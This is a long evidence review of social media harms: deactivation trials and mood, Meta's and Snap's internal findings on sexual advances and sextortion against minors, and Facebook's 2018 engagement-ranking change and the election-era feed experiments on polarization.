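The trial in effect compared Instagram with other apps, not with time away from a phone. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram used it about 20 minutes less a day and spent essentially all of that time on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. People who left Facebook freed up 37 minutes a day and spent about three-quarters of it on other apps.

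The Instagram result therefore estimates how much worse Instagram is than whatever people used instead. If they switched to TikTok and it was just as bad for them, a trial like this would find no effect from quitting Instagram, even if both apps did considerable harm. Regulators who want to know about one app can use the estimate directly, but it isn't much help in predicting what would happen if someone gave up social media altogether.

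The participants were also unusual. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users, and under 1% of them ended up in the trial. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble heavier users of each app in traits such as race, education and political party, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. People who can't bear to be without Instagram are unlikely to give it up for $25 a week, and they may be the people an outsider would worry about.

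### Young women and people already in distress

In the Instagram trial, emotional state improved most among women aged 18 to 24, by 0.111 standard deviations. That is about 40% of the average effect of a psychological intervention. The gains for men and for older women were less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison before the trial, and the statistical evidence that the four groups differed was borderline. The focus on young women was not arbitrary, however, because Meta's researchers and many outsiders had already named them as the people most at risk on Instagram. The result therefore deserves some weight, but a new trial should confirm it before anyone relies on its size. Generalizing it to other apps would also be a mistake, because on Facebook the gains were larger among people over 35 than among younger adults.

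The trial gives less support than the earlier one in 2018 to the idea that social media does most harm to people who are already struggling. The 2018 trial found larger benefits among people who began with worse moods. In this trial, such participants did not gain detectably more than the others, and neither did the heaviest users, who gave up the most. Comparisons within a trial are less precise than its overall result, so neither finding is conclusive.

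The average gain of 0.06 SD from deactivating Facebook could reflect a slight improvement in everyone or a large one in a few people. Finding out which would require a trial that deliberately recruited people with depression. To answer the question that matters most in court, those people would have to be teenagers.

### Longitudinal studies

Most of the evidence on teenagers comes from surveys. Some are longitudinal, meaning that researchers question the same people repeatedly over months or years. Teague and colleagues (2026) brought together 153 longitudinal studies. These improve on a single survey because they show what came first. If 13-year-olds who use social media heavily are more depressed at 14 than their earlier mood would predict, their depression at 14 can't have caused their use at 13.

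Something else, such as being excluded by classmates, could still have caused both. Combining 153 studies makes the estimate of the correlation more precise, but if most of the studies have this problem, the combined estimate has it too.

In a rare check on how much this matters, Allcott and colleagues reanalyzed the data from their 2020 trial as if they had not run an experiment, first by comparing heavier and lighter users and then by following the same people over time. Both sets of estimates differed unpredictably from the experimental result, and some had the wrong sign. The participants were adults in an election season, so longitudinal studies of teenagers may be more accurate. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat a correlation of, say, 0.1 as an estimate of the apps' effect.

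### Effects on a whole peer group

A more basic objection to deactivation experiments is that participants quit alone. A 14-year-old who leaves Instagram for a month while her friends stay misses the group chat and perhaps a party, and when she comes home everyone else is still on their phones. If her whole class left together, they might make plans in person, and nobody would be left out. Haidt and Rausch argue in After Babel that estimates from individuals are too low because they don't account for such network effects or for the sensitivity of puberty.

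This argument is plausible, and the 2020 trial can't rule it out. But the group effect isn't necessarily much larger, since a class that leaves together also loses a way of keeping in touch. The best evidence so far comes from Facebook's early years, when the site opened to one group of colleges after another in 2004 and 2005. Students on each campus gained access at about the same time, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) could compare students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. They found that its arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 SD, and some of their evidence pointed to unfavorable social comparison as the reason.

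That is about 40% larger than the effect of quitting Facebook in 2020. The difference is in the direction Haidt and Rausch would expect, but it is modest. The comparison is loose because Facebook in 2004 had no news feed and a tiny fraction of its later users.

Newer policies may provide better evidence. In 2025 Australia raised the minimum age for a social media account to 16, which affects whole friendship groups at once but leaves no similar group of Australian teenagers for comparison. Some of those under 16 will also find ways around it. Pilots in Britain restricted teenagers' use in 2026, but pilots are usually better at showing whether families can keep to the limits than whether mood improves. A larger trial in Bradford, called IRL, is testing limits on social media among pupils at the same schools, but it has not yet produced results.

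### The dispute among researchers

Haidt and Rausch think that people confuse whether social media is safe for children today with whether it caused the rise in adolescent depression after the early 2010s. They argue that parents and legislators need only know whether it is safe, and that it is not. Part of their case rests on direct harms such as sextortion, which deactivation experiments do not measure. On depression and anxiety, they cite a 2025 review by Burnell and colleagues in which people who cut down on social media for a sustained period gained about 0.22 SD in well-being. They note that this is about as large as the estimated effect of childhood maltreatment on the risk of depression.

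The comparison with maltreatment is weaker than it looks from the matching numbers. The social media figure is based on how people rate their well-being after choosing to take part in an experiment, while the maltreatment figure measures a lasting increase in the risk of an illness. The figure of 0.22 is also well above the estimates from the 2020 trial, probably because many studies ask people to cut down on all social media instead of a single app, and because many studies are small. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials of at least a week's abstention, with estimates ranging from 0.02 SD among 151 people to 0.47 SD among 140. The average, weighted toward the more precise trials, was 0.11 SD.

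In 2024, Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who has long doubted claims that media cause harm, pooled experiments on social media and concluded that the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescent development, argued in *Nature* the same year that researchers had looked hard for large effects and found small and mixed ones. In her view, young people who already have mental health problems tend to use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that such reviews understate the harm by mixing heavy social media use with other screen time, depression with general well-being, and girls with boys and adults.

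The result for young women on Instagram fits that reply, but the lack of a larger benefit for heavy users does not. Ferguson's conclusion also looks too strong for Facebook, because a trial with 17,802 people at the final survey has since found an effect. The effect was small, at 0.06 SD, so he could reasonably call it trivial.

Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge who co-leads the Bradford trial, is harder to place on either side. In 2019 she and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. But in a 2022 study she led, heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. If the effect depends that much on age, an average over all teenagers could hide it, and a trial of adults would almost certainly miss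 it.

Some of the disagreement is about whether a small average effect matters. Suppose that 10% of teenagers would be depressed without social media, and that it worsens everyone's mood by 0.06 SD. If moods follow a bell curve, the share past the same threshold for depression rises to about 11%, which is 11,000 more depressed teenagers in every million. With an effect of 0.22 SD, the share would rise to about 14%. Even the smaller effect might matter a good deal to a health ministry, though a doctor would hardly notice it in one patient.

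Explaining past trends with either number requires further assumptions. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, and the effect of leaving Instagram in that age group was about 17% as large. Allcott and colleagues warn that this does not mean Instagram caused 17% of the decline, since five weeks off one app is very different from 15 years of everybody joining. Haidt and Rausch conclude in a chapter for the *World Happiness Report* that social media was a major contributor to declining mental health, but in After Babel they say more cautiously that the scale of harm "suggests (though does not prove)" this.

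### How the insiders' claims held up

Later evidence supports the direction of Mercury's result for the average adult on Facebook, more clearly for depression than for anxiety. The large trial did not measure loneliness or social comparison, so the researcher's claim that the effect on comparison was causal has only indirect support, mostly from the college study. Nobody outside the case can compare the size of Mercury's effect with later results until the pilot's figures are public.

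Meta's reassurances were less accurate. According to the school districts' lawyers, the company told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products were harmful to teenage girls. That may have been literally true if the pilot included only adults, but Meta had also stopped a project from which it might have learned more. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2024 that correlation is not causation. That is correct, but by then outside researchers had published several randomized trials in which leaving Facebook improved people's mood, and Meta's own staff had helped run the largest one. The company's claim in 2026 that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" is also too strong. It would have been fair to say that the published trials found a small link for adults and that no large trial has measured it in teenagers.

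For vulnerable teenagers, all four parts of the test remain unresolved. A 15-year-old with depression differs from the participants in the 2020 trial in age, health and probably what Instagram shows her, so the small average effect in adults is weak evidence both that she is safe and that quitting would help her.

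## Unwanted sexual contact, sextortion and bullying

Unwanted sexual messages and bullying are direct harms, so surveys can answer many questions about them that, for mood, only a randomized trial could answer. Meta ran a very large survey of such harms in 2021. By then, some staff at Meta and Snap had already written about specific features that put children in contact with strangers.

### Meta's survey of bad experiences

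Instagram's own researchers surveyed users about bad experiences on the app in the summer of 2021, and 237,923 people responded. Arturo Béjar, then a consultant at Instagram, took the results to senior executives. According to Instagram (2024), a set of internal slides that became public as a court exhibit, the researchers asked each person about five problems chosen at random from a list of 22, which ranged from spam to sexual advances. Each problem was therefore put to roughly 54,000 people, who could say that it had happened in the past seven days, longer ago or never.

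The results for 13- to 15-year-olds come from the slides and from The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, a report on the states' trial against Meta:

| Experience on Instagram in the past seven days | Ages 13 to 15 |
|---|---|
| Saw someone else being bullied | 27% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Saw violent images | 12.8% |
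| Were bullied | 14.4% of boys, 8.6% of girls |
| Saw self-harm or threats of it | 8.4% |

Béjar first gave executives a much higher figure for sexual advances, 24.4%, which news reports such as the Inquirer's *Ex-Meta employee tells US Senate company failed to protect teens' safety* repeated. He told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that the research team had later revised it to 13%. The first figure seems to have left out teenagers who reported none of the five problems studied. About 54% of this age group reported at least one, and 54% of 24.4% is 13.2%. The same correction reduces the first figure for social comparison from 39.4% to about 21%, the figure the states showed in court.

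The answers are good evidence that these teenagers received what they took for a sexual advance, but poor evidence of who sent it. Among users of all ages, 93.8% of the advances came from strangers, who could be 45-year-old men, other 15-year-olds or bots advertising pornography. Some respondents probably reported older incidents as having happened in the past week, which would inflate the figure, while others may have been too embarrassed to report an advance. The researchers also knew the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the survey.

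The weekly figure also can't be converted into a monthly one. If the same teenagers receive advances every week, the share over four weeks stays at 13%, but if each week's victims are a new random 13% of teenagers, it rises to 43%. Béjar said this was probably the largest-scale sexual harassment of teenagers ever, but one week of data from one app isn't enough to test that claim.

The survey compared users who had received the changes that Instagram's community teams made in the first half of 2021 with users who had not. Those who had them saw disturbing violence less often and had less trouble posting. The slides list no improvement in bullying or sexual advances, though Meta made the comparison only for problems that a team was already working on.

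### Why counting posts gives a lower figure

Meta's public safety reports made the problem look much smaller because they measured "prevalence", the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. Prevalence can be low even when most teenagers see such a post every week. For example, if 5 in every 10,000 views are of posts that break the rules on bullying, teenagers who look at 2,000 posts a week will see one on average, and about 63% of them will see at least one.

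When Béjar ran Facebook's safety tools, before 2015, well over 90% of the problems that users reported did not violate company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. Sexual advances are even harder to count by reviewing posts, because 68.6% of them arrived by direct message.

Few people report bad experiences, so the company's complaint records are a poor measure of how common they are. Béjar told executives that 51% of users had a bad experience in a given week, that 1% of those users reported it, and that 2% of the reports led to a removal. Out of 10,000 users, that would be 5,100 with a bad experience, 51 reports and one removal.

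Béjar set this out in an email to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives on October 5, 2021, the day Frances Haugen testified to Congress, as Fortune (2023) reported. Béjar said that Adam Mosseri asked for a meeting and Zuckerberg never replied. He mainly proposed giving teenagers a simple way to flag an unwanted advance and say why it was unwanted. Facebook had once built a similar tool for bullying, with wording tested on teenagers, and the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed it had risen from 11% to 82%, but the company had since dropped it. Béjar also wanted Meta to publish survey results as regularly as its earnings. In September 2023, he said, Instagram still had no button for reporting a sexual advance.

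Meta's lawyers told a New Mexico jury that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). That is a fair answer to the charge that Meta promised perfect safety, but a parent who read one of these warnings could hardly have guessed that one in eight young teenagers reported a sexual advance every week.

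### Warnings about friend suggestions

Béjar was describing harm that had already happened, but other staff had identified one of its causes years earlier. In June 2019 Meta tested which accounts Instagram recommended to adults who had behaved inappropriately toward children, and found that 26% of the accounts recommended to these "groomers" belonged to teenagers. Anyone who followed minors' accounts would receive suggestions for more of them. In October 2020 an employee wrote that another feature, People You May Know, was responsible for 80% of the adult-minor connections that broke company rules. Both documents appear in the New Mexico judge's August decision, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

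Without the matching figure for ordinary adults, we can't tell from the 26% how strongly the system favored teenagers for this group. And if People You May Know produced 80% of all connections, it would produce about 80% of the bad ones even if it had no special tendency to match predators with children. But Meta's software was introducing children to adults the company had reason to distrust, and Meta could have stopped that without knowing how the rates compared.

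Staff made at least one real forecast, about encryption. A 2018 report noted that Instagram had trouble detecting grooming because it did not collect users' ages and rarely reviewed messages, and that it would soon lose access to messages unless a user reported them. Hughes (2026) reported in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* that Brian Levine, an expert witness for the state, read the passage to the jury. Facebook Messenger is now encrypted so that Meta can't read the chats, while Instagram users can opt in to encryption. The forecast was nearly certain to come true, since a company can't scan messages it can't read. The number of additional children harmed as a result is unknown.

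Meta was slow to act on the warnings. According to Levine, a senior policy executive wrote in 2023 that the company had limits on contact between adults and minors but had never enforced them. The main change came in 2024 with Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram applies to teenagers by default. According to MLex (2026), a product director, Francesco Fogu, testified that Teen Accounts grew out of the 2023 presentation to Mosseri that lawyers had edited. One of the statistics the lawyers removed was that teenagers saw content about bullying, self-harm, hate and nudity 1.5 times as often as adults did. Fogu said the team placed removed material later in the presentation.

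### Sextortion on Snapchat

Sextortion means threatening to publish sexual images of someone to get money or more images from them. The evidence of what Snap's staff knew about it comes mainly from the New Mexico Attorney General's *Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint for Abatement and Civil Penalties*, in which the state's lawyers chose the quotations.

In May 2021 Snap employees discussed how to make it harder for predators to find minors through search and Quick Add, the feature that suggests new friends. They proposed walling minors off from people outside their networks, and one employee called this "probably the most important long-term thing we need to work on". That October a Snap vice president told a Senate subcommittee that the app made it hard for adult strangers to find minors. In January 2022 Snap stopped showing 13- to 17-year-olds in Quick Add unless they had a certain number of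 friends in common with the other user.

Snap's test in May 2023 showed that the fix was only partial. An account registered to a minor received random friend suggestions after adding one or two friends, and suggestions to add many adults after adding several adults. Staff also knew that some offenders first befriended two or three children on a gaming platform so that Snapchat would suggest those children's friends.

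Other employees worried about reports that nobody acted on. One account was still active after 75 complaints mentioning nudes, minors or extortion. In November 2022 a safety employee calculated that users were reporting sextortion about 10,000 times a month, and a colleague replied that this was probably a "small fraction" of the total.

In March 2023 Snap reviewed nine confirmed offenders with 279 victims between them and found that 30% of the victims had reported the crime. If that share held generally and each victim who reported did so once, 10,000 reports a month would mean about 33,000 victims. The colleague was right that most victims don't report, but "small fraction" may have been a slight exaggeration. The review also found that Snap had taken no action on any of the reports, often because the messages contained no image that broke its rules.

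Snap responded to the lawsuit by saying it had made "deliberate design choices" to keep strangers from discovering minors (Ortutay, 2024, *Unredacted messages show Snapchat’s inaction on abuse, lawsuit claims*). The 2022 change to Quick Add was one such choice, but Snap found large gaps when it tested the change.

An earlier reassurance from Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, proved less accurate. In 2012 he played down the idea that people would use disappearing photos for sexting, saying that a few seconds with a picture was "unlikely to get anyone going". Ten years later, in a British study that circulated inside Snap, 82% of respondents said that people who send nudes usually or always use Snapchat. Young people told the researchers this was partly because the images disappear.

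### Children in virtual reality

Meta's virtual reality headsets are meant for children aged 10 and older, but internal documents suggested that in some virtual rooms 80% to 90% of users were under 10. These rooms may have been unusual, so the figure can't be applied to virtual reality as a whole. Sattizahn, the former Meta researcher, said children got in by sharing a parent's headset or giving a false age.

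Sattizahn says when his team interviewed a mother about sexual harm to a child under 13, Meta erased the record as "too risky". Meta says privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Sattizahn replies that the mother had consented and that the team had recorded nothing that could identify the child.

Sattizahn and his colleagues wanted better age checks and a tool to cut off abusive speech as it happened, which he says Meta rejected as "too difficult". Meta points to its parental controls and default settings for teenagers. Sattizahn replies that few families use the controls, and that the default settings fail when the company doesn't know who is a teenager. His account of the mechanism is plausible, because live speech leaves less to review than a written message. The number of children harmed is still unknown, and some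 of the best evidence is gone if Meta did erase interviews of this kind.

### What outsiders found

Outside evidence strongly supports the insiders on the direction and mechanism of the harm. New Mexico's investigators set up a profile of a 13-year-old girl on Meta's platforms, and abusers flooded it with images and solicitations, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). Adults on Snapchat pressed another underage decoy for sexual images. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico sues Snap, saying it fosters sexual exploitation of children* also describes a man who received 18 years in prison after raping an 11-year-old girl he had met through Quick Add. Decoys show that abusers can reach children on these platforms, but not how often ordinary children encounter them, because investigators design the profiles to be found.

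ASCL's *Understanding and Combatting Youth Experiences of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, a British study of 480 young people aged 12 to 18, reached a similar conclusion. It names Quick Add as one of the features that enable sexual harassment on Snapchat, and direct messages as a route for it on Instagram. A campaign group warned in November 2019 that both apps made minors' accounts easy for abusers to find, 18 months before Snap's staff discussed the problem in the emails now public.

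The size of the problem is harder to estimate. In Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025*, one in five teenagers said they had experienced sextortion, and one in six victims had been 12 or younger the first time. In Snap's *What you need to know about Financial Sextortion*, 65% of teenagers and young adults said that they or their friends had been targets of scams or hacking that could lead to it, on any platform. Including friends makes a large difference. If one person in ten had been a target and everyone answered for themselves and nine friends, about 65% would say yes. Thorn's figure is therefore more useful, but it covers all apps and isn't limited to a particular week, so it can't confirm Meta's 13% or Snap's 10,000.

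Police figures are no better a measure. A New Mexico agent testified to receiving dozens of reports a month about local victims of sextortion on Instagram, but his commander called most of Meta's reports "junk tips". Hughes reported that about two-thirds of the country's specialist police units at one point declined to accept them. When the quality of a company's reporting changes this much, a rise or fall in its totals is weak evidence of a change in crime.

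Researchers have also begun to test whether the new protections work. A 2025 study of Instagram's Teen Accounts concluded that the app was failing to protect minors, and a 2026 audit of child safety tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported both failures and successes. Béjar co-wrote the 2025 study with Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico, so it doesn't independently confirm Béjar's warnings. Snap's test of Quick Add is in some ways more persuasive, since the company had no reason to make its product look bad.

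### Did anyone foresee the extortion of boys?

In organized financial sextortion, criminals typically pose as a girl, persuade a boy to send a sexual picture and then demand money. The offenders in Snap's 2023 review had an average of 31 victims each, which looks more like a business than a personal obsession. One victim on Instagram was a 15-year-old boy whose parent, a head teacher in Santa Fe, told the court about it.

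No insider is known to have predicted this crime before it became common. Staff at Meta and Snap had foreseen several of the conditions that enabled it, including friend suggestions that reach strangers and images that do not really disappear. But they were mostly thinking of an adult who wanted sex or sexual images from a child. When Snap employees wrote about sextortion in 2022, they were describing thousands of existing reports.

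Meta's survey could easily have missed sextortion too, since its list of 22 problems didn't include it. A boy who thinks he is flirting with a girl his own age would not report an "unwanted" advance. By the time he learns otherwise, he is being blackmailed, and the survey had no question about blackmail. For now, sextortion seems to count as a missed harm. An earlier warning may still turn up, although lawyers suing these companies would have had good reason to publicize one.

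### How the warnings scored

| Warning or reassurance | Mechanism | Direction | Size | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta staff, 2019–20: friend suggestions lead predators to children | Supported | Supported | Internal counts only | Supported |
| Meta's survey, 2021: 13% of young teenagers receive sexual advances in a week | Supported | Supported | Plausible, no close outside check | Supported |
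| Snap staff, 2021: Quick Add helps predators find minors | Supported | Supported | Not forecast | Supported |
| Snap staff, 2022: reports understate sextortion | Supported | Supported | Perhaps overstated | Not specified |
| Meta's virtual reality researchers: young children face sexual harm | Plausible | Plausible | Unresolved | Young children present, harm unmeasured |
| Spiegel, 2012: disappearing photos won't be used much for sexting | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not specified |

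Insiders predicted these harms much better than they predicted effects on mood, and the task was easier. An engineer who knows that Instagram suggests accounts similar to those a user already follows can work out what it will suggest to a man who follows 12-year-old girls, and can check the same day with a test account. Nobody can tell from a feed's design whether it will make a girl sadder over two years, because that also depends on her friends, her temperament and what she would have done instead.

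These harms are also easier to confirm, for similar reasons. One conviction is enough to prove that a man used Quick Add to reach a child, but one teenager's depression can't prove that Instagram causes depression. Averages don't hide these harms either, because nobody would treat the friendly messages children receive as offsetting the sexual ones.

It is hard to tell how much abuse the apps add to the total, because some offenders would have found victims elsewhere. The same is true of bullying, which schools had long before Instagram. An assistant principal in Albuquerque testified that social media "exacerbates what we already knew was there", and she may well be right. But Meta's survey of how many boys were bullied on Instagram in a given week doesn't show how many of them would not have been bullied otherwise.

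## Facebook's 2018 feed change and political hostility

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ordered posts in its News Feed, where users spent most of their time. Mark Zuckerberg said the change would strengthen the bonds between people and improve their well-being. Within about a year, the company's own data scientists were writing that the change rewarded outrage and helped falsehoods spread. Outside researchers have since tested parts of both claims. Testing for an effect on political hostility is harder than testing for an effect on mood, because more hostile politics would also affect people who never open the app.

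### How the score worked

Facebook used engagement-based ranking, which means ordering posts by how likely a user is to click, comment, share or keep watching. The 2018 change gave far more weight to responses that looked like conversation, which the company called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article that drew on leaked documents, gave the points for each response:

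| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

The company then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

In simplified form, the software predicted how people would respond to each post and put the posts with the highest expected scores at the top. Suppose it predicts that out of 100 people who see a holiday photo, 20 will like it and one will write a significant comment. At one point per like and 30 per significant comment, the photo scores 50. A post attacking a local politician, with 5 predicted likes and 6 predicted significant comments, scores 185. The attack ranks higher, even though only about half as many people are expected to respond to it. The published weights were the same for friendly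 and furious comments.

Facebook also boosted a post if it expected people further down a chain of reshares to comment on it or share it again. Staff called this "downstream MSI", after the initials of the new goal.

### Zuckerberg's forecast and the staff's warnings

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. At launch, he predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook but that the time would be more valuable, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other. Part of this forecast was right. Time on the site fell, and users found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Hagey and Horwitz report no measurement of well-being, so that part of the forecast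 is unresolved.

He also expected "some measures of engagement" to fall, which is too vague to score. Inside Facebook, staff hoped engagement would rise, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and the company feared that people would eventually stop using the site. The change slowed the decline in comments. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports that by early 2019 total engagement was 50% higher than in 2018, according to the tracking company NewsWhip, and that "angry" was the most common reaction to political stories.

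One of the first complaints from outside Facebook came in the fall of 2018, when Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook executive to say that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things white people say, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they carried as much weight as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took the email seriously. They wrote that the new approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

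In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the feed change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Many parties, including some that had themselves become more negative, were worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

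All these warnings came after the launch, so they are mostly internal measurements. The data scientists had months of results, whereas Zuckerberg had to predict what would happen. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the site had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

### The fixes staff proposed

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on the downstream boost. In early tests, cutting the boost for posts about civic issues and health reduced the spread of false content, though the size of that reduction is not public. Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

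Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her notes, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced interactions. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for subjects like politics the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. The data scientist who wanted to limit deep reshares had made a similar argument more than two years earlier.

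Facebook replied publicly that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Facebook was right about the history. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that when Americans rate both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one has widened by about 0.6 points a year for four decades. But Facebook could still have made this trend worse.

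The reply also answered a claim that the data scientists had not made, that the ranking made citizens more hostile to their opponents. They had written that the ranking changed what people saw and what publishers and parties produced. Those changes don't necessarily make people more hostile, since people may see more angry posts and scroll past them.

### What people saw

Some of the clearest evidence that engagement-based ranking favors hostile posts comes from Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts Twitter's ranking selected with those users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking amplified emotional posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking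 chose. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports newer research which found that the feed on X, formerly Twitter, promotes posts that conflict with users' own values, possibly because people stop to argue with them, which is much the same mechanism Peretti described.

The evidence on Facebook's own change is less clear. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) tracked how Americans engaged with links to 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. Engagement rose after the 2018 change. The distance between the sites that liberals and conservatives clicked on also grew moderately, as did the share of clicks that went to low-quality sites, but both gradually fell again until early 2020.

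This fits the data scientists' account, but many other things happened in American politics in 2018. In early 2020 Facebook apparently reduced the weight of reshares to limit divisive and low-quality posts, yet in the same data the ideological distance and the low-quality share then rose more sharply than in 2018. The pandemic began at about the same time and may well explain that rise, but then some other event could explain the smaller rise in 2018.

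### Trials during the 2020 election

Meta and university researchers ran several randomized trials on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Three of them changed the feed for three months, each with more than 20,000 Facebook users. One, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which lists the newest posts first. Another removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

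None of the three changes detectably affected polarization. Participants with a chronological feed spent much less time on the apps, and those without reshares knew less about the news, but neither group's political attitudes measurably changed. People who saw fewer like-minded sources engaged more with the like-minded posts that remained.

Leaving the apps altogether also made little difference to political hostility. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results of the six-week deactivation trial that slightly improved people's moods. The effects on hostility toward the other party, division over policy and trust in the election were precisely estimated and close to zero. People who quit participated less in politics, and most of the drop was in online activity.

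Meta's Nick Clegg wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions* that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's apps "alone" cause harmful polarization. That is a fair summary of trials in which individual users had a different feed for three months, but it can't be applied to the 2018 change, because none of the trials compared the new ranking with the one it replaced. By autumn 2020 Facebook had also reduced the downstream boost for civic posts, so the ranked feed in the trials was probably milder than the one the data scientists had complained about. Most participants had been using Facebook for years, so if the feed had already made them more hostile, three months may have been too short to undo it.

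### The emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that participants with a normal feed in the chronological feed trial may have seen less misinformation than usual for a little over half of the trial. It ran from September 24 to December 23, and around the election Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud.

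This matters most for a finding by Guess and colleagues that seemed to contradict the data scientists. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sites' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from election day until the following March. They concluded that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the difference in the trial.

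A calculation supports them on the size of the difference but not on its direction, though it is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. If the measures had cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole trial, then without the measures the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less of it than the chronological feed. The measures covered only part of the trial, so the true correction is probably smaller.

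Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues think this is not enough, because the ranking changed during the trial and readers had no way of knowing. Guess and colleagues also found less uncivil content in Facebook's chronological feed. This supports the data scientists in one respect, because it means the ranking was still favoring incivility even while it limited untrustworthy sources.

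According to this objection, the trial compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that was safer than usual, so it could have missed an effect of the ordinary ranking on hostility. However, the deactivation trial, which ended around the election, also found no effect on hostility.

### Newer trials on X, Facebook and Reddit

Researchers have since done experiments without the companies' help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people in 2023 to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's X feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024, published in *Science* in 2025). Stray and colleagues used a similar extension to test five alternative rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit around the 2024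 election.

| Trial | People | Length | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranked or chronological feed | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected in either direction |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 points warmer toward the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 points colder toward the other party |
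| Stray and colleagues: five alternative rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap between the parties' ratings 1.5 points smaller |

All points are on the scale from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues defined a hostile post as one that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to cooperating with the other party. Moving these posts down the feed made participants less angry and sad while they were scrolling, but not when they were surveyed afterwards. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

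This is good evidence that hostile posts cause some hostility. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the true effect of seeing fewer of them could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 points. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day also had roughly the same effect as moving 85 down, which is odd and suggests that chance affected at least one of the estimates.

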